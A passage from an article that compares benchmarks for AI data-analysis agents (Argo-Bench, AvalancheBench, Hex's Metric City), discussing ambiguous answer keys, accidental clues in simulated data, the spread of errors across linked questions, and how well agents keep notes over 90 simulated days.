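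Forecast scores are less informative than the share of ranges that contained the true value, because the scores depend on the reference each task uses. When the researchers regraded 47 forecasts of couriers' base pay in June against a tighter reference, the average score fell from 84.7 to 6.0, even though the forecasts were typically within 1.6% of the true value. The researchers also set seven of the reference figures after seeing the outcomes, but leaving out the affected tasks changes no model's overall score by more than 3.8 points.

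### What the hidden record can't settle

A simulator records what happened, but that record doesn't settle what a question means. One task is to count the orders turned away because kitchens were full. The answer key counts orders that the platform itself refused, which came to 5,811 in January. Opus 5.5 found the code for these refusals but left it out because it took the question to mean orders that the restaurants had rejected. None of the 47 runs matched the key. When the prompt explained that the platform did the refusing, 18 runs matched it. The researchers concede that the original wording was too vague.

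Another task is to measure how long the platform holds back restaurants' money. Astra used each payment's payment date and scored 100. Opus used the date each payment cleared the bank, said so, and scored zero. Their totals differ by 7.3%. Either date could be right at some company, and an analyst who stated the choice, as Opus did, would usually get a correction instead of a zero.

Answer keys from a simulator can also contain mistakes. In a task about couriers who use someone else's identity, the original key listed 249 couriers to remove, but the platform had already removed 138 of them. Agents that left those 138 out lost marks until the researchers corrected the key and regraded the runs.

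Simulated data can also contain accidental clues. When an item is missing from an order, the restaurant normally pays 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the refund. The simulator chose a percentage with some random variation for the refunds it planted. Of 424,807 refunds for missing items, 664 had an unusual percentage, all from the 98 restaurants that the simulator had altered. Opus and Astra mostly found this pattern, so they didn't have to search the whole city. They still had to separate the fraudsters from 72 honest restaurants with sloppy kitchens and loyal customers, and most runs froze payments to the honest restaurants too.

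The scores for decisions also depend on the simulator's assumptions. Opus's $3.09 million is the simulator's prediction of what would happen if the platform paid fewer quests, and real couriers might react differently. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore say that Argo-Bench compares agents but doesn't estimate how well they would do at a real company.

### A warehouse without leftovers

The warehouse contains no abandoned tables that overlap with current ones, and no figures that conflict between tables. The consultants named this as the biggest difference from their customers' systems. The researchers deliberately left out such tables and figures because if an old table conflicted with a new one, the right answer would depend on an unwritten convention. They could have added a semantic layer to settle such conflicts, as Hex did for its invented retailer, Shorelane. But the test would then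 partly measure how well an agent uses the layer, and they wanted to test how well it explores an unfamiliar warehouse.

This reason is strong for business terms. If two tables disagree about revenue because one includes cancelled orders, a simulation can't determine which one the finance department prefers. The reason is weaker for plain facts. The simulator has the true number of orders in April, so a table that stopped updating halfway through the month would be wrong. A designer could plant such a table along with enough evidence to expose it, such as the date of its last row, and the question would still have a clear answer. Agents would then have to choose between similar tables, as OpenAI's staff do.

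Argo-Bench does contain a mild version of this problem. For about two weeks after a failed payment, the contracts and the billing history differ on who is a member, and more than half of the runs relied on the contracts. Agents might therefore do noticeably worse in a warehouse that also had years of abandoned tables.

### How one error spreads through a report

The tasks in Argo-Bench are independent, whereas a business review usually contains several linked figures. In *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a hidden world to study how errors pass from one answer to the next. The benchmark has three tasks with 58 questions in total. The agent gets all the questions for a task at once and writes one report.

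One task uses an invented clothing brand with 20 products and five types of customer, such as golfers and sailors. No table records which product a review is about or which type of customer wrote it, so the agent has to infer both from the text. Reviewers use nicknames, and "trail shoes" could mean the men's or the women's model. If the agent assigns those reviews to the wrong shoe, its average ratings, its account of when quality fell and its advice on where to invest can all be wrong. The researchers call this spread of errors the avalanche effect.

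The hidden world also gives designers the right answers to questions about causes. In a task about travel adverts, polished pictures get more clicks than casual photos, with a gap of 8.35%. The designers know that polish has no direct effect because they wrote the rule for clicks. The travel agency used polished pictures more often for popular subjects such as festivals, so comparing pictures of the same subject shrinks the gap to 3.88%. Hex's task on split shipments had a similar trap, but its data could not show which explanation was right.

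The best of five combinations of model and harness scored 0.82 out of 1. The researchers traced the lost points for four of the combinations and attributed 51.5% of those points to misunderstood requirements. They also found that 29% came from questions that failed because the agent had reused a wrong or unsuitable result from another question. These groups overlap, since the first describes the cause of a mistake and the second how it spread. The errors that started these chains accounted for about 13% more, bringing the total to 42.2%, so each point lost to a starting error led to the loss of roughly two more.

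An overall score is harder to interpret when several questions depend on the same data. Suppose a report has 20 questions and eight of them depend on the same product labels. An agent that gets the labels wrong and an agent that makes eight unrelated mistakes would both score 60%, but the first could fix all eight answers with one correction.

AvalancheBench is narrower than Argo-Bench in other respects. Its tables are few and well documented, so a failure can't come from choosing the wrong one. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, which sells the database functions that the agents used to read text and images. Only 2.5% of lost points came from wrong output by these functions, while 36.3% came from agents that misused or avoided them. That finding suits Snowflake, so the test would be worth repeating with another company's tools.

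### Ninety days at the same company

Every Argo-Bench task starts with an empty file system, so an agent can't use what it learned about memberships in one task when it starts the next. An employee would remember, and Izzy Miller's 90-day simulation, which dbt Labs mentioned, tests whether an agent does too.

The simulation is a Hex prototype called Metric City. Miller described it in an episode of LangChain's *Max Agency* podcast, and ZenML's *Building Production Data Agents with Long-Running Context and Iterative Workflows* (2026) summarises the conversation. Metric City simulates Shorelane, a company whose data warehouse has planted faults such as empty cells and joins that don't quite work. Each simulated day, the dbt models run and new rows arrive. Products launch, fraud occurs and pipelines may break.

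For 90 days, staff send the agent emails that ask questions or contain information. After replying, the agent can finish for the day or keep working for as long as it chooses. It might investigate something odd, write down what it has learned or tidy the company wiki.

Many of the test questions are close to impossible on day zero, because the agent doesn't yet have the context it needs. An ideal agent would have collected all of it by day 90 and answer every question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 4% right on day zero and 24% on day 90. *Building data agents at Hex* (2026), a listener's notes on the same episode, gives the same figures.

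The 20-point rise suggests that the model learned something useful, but also that it missed or failed to use most of what it needed. Hex has not published how many questions there are or how much the results vary between runs, and it tested the model with simple tools instead of its full product. Some of the gain could come from the warehouse, which has 90 more days of data by the end. Hex could check this by giving the day-90 questions to a second agent with the same warehouse but an empty wiki. The gap between the two agents would show how much the notes helped.

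Giving a third agent a complete and correct wiki would show whether the low score came from taking notes badly or from using them badly. The distinction matters because Anthropic's agent barely improved when it could search thousands of old SQL files, even though many of them contained the answer, while OpenAI's agent was much faster with its saved corrections.

Keeping notes can also do harm. According to ZenML, Hex found that agents cope very badly with conflicting information, and Sonnet 4.6 could spend 30 minutes second-guessing itself. If the agent saves a user's wrong definition of a metric, that definition may later conflict with the data team's. Hex therefore keeps the agent's memory of individual users separate from the data team's definitions. A 90-day test can also show whether the agent keeps its notes up to date.

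Metric City is very expensive to run, and Miller plans to make it open source. Argo-Bench would allow a cheaper test, because all 210 of its tasks use one warehouse. Researchers could give an agent the tasks in sequence, let it keep its notes, and compare its later scores with those of an agent that starts fresh on each task.
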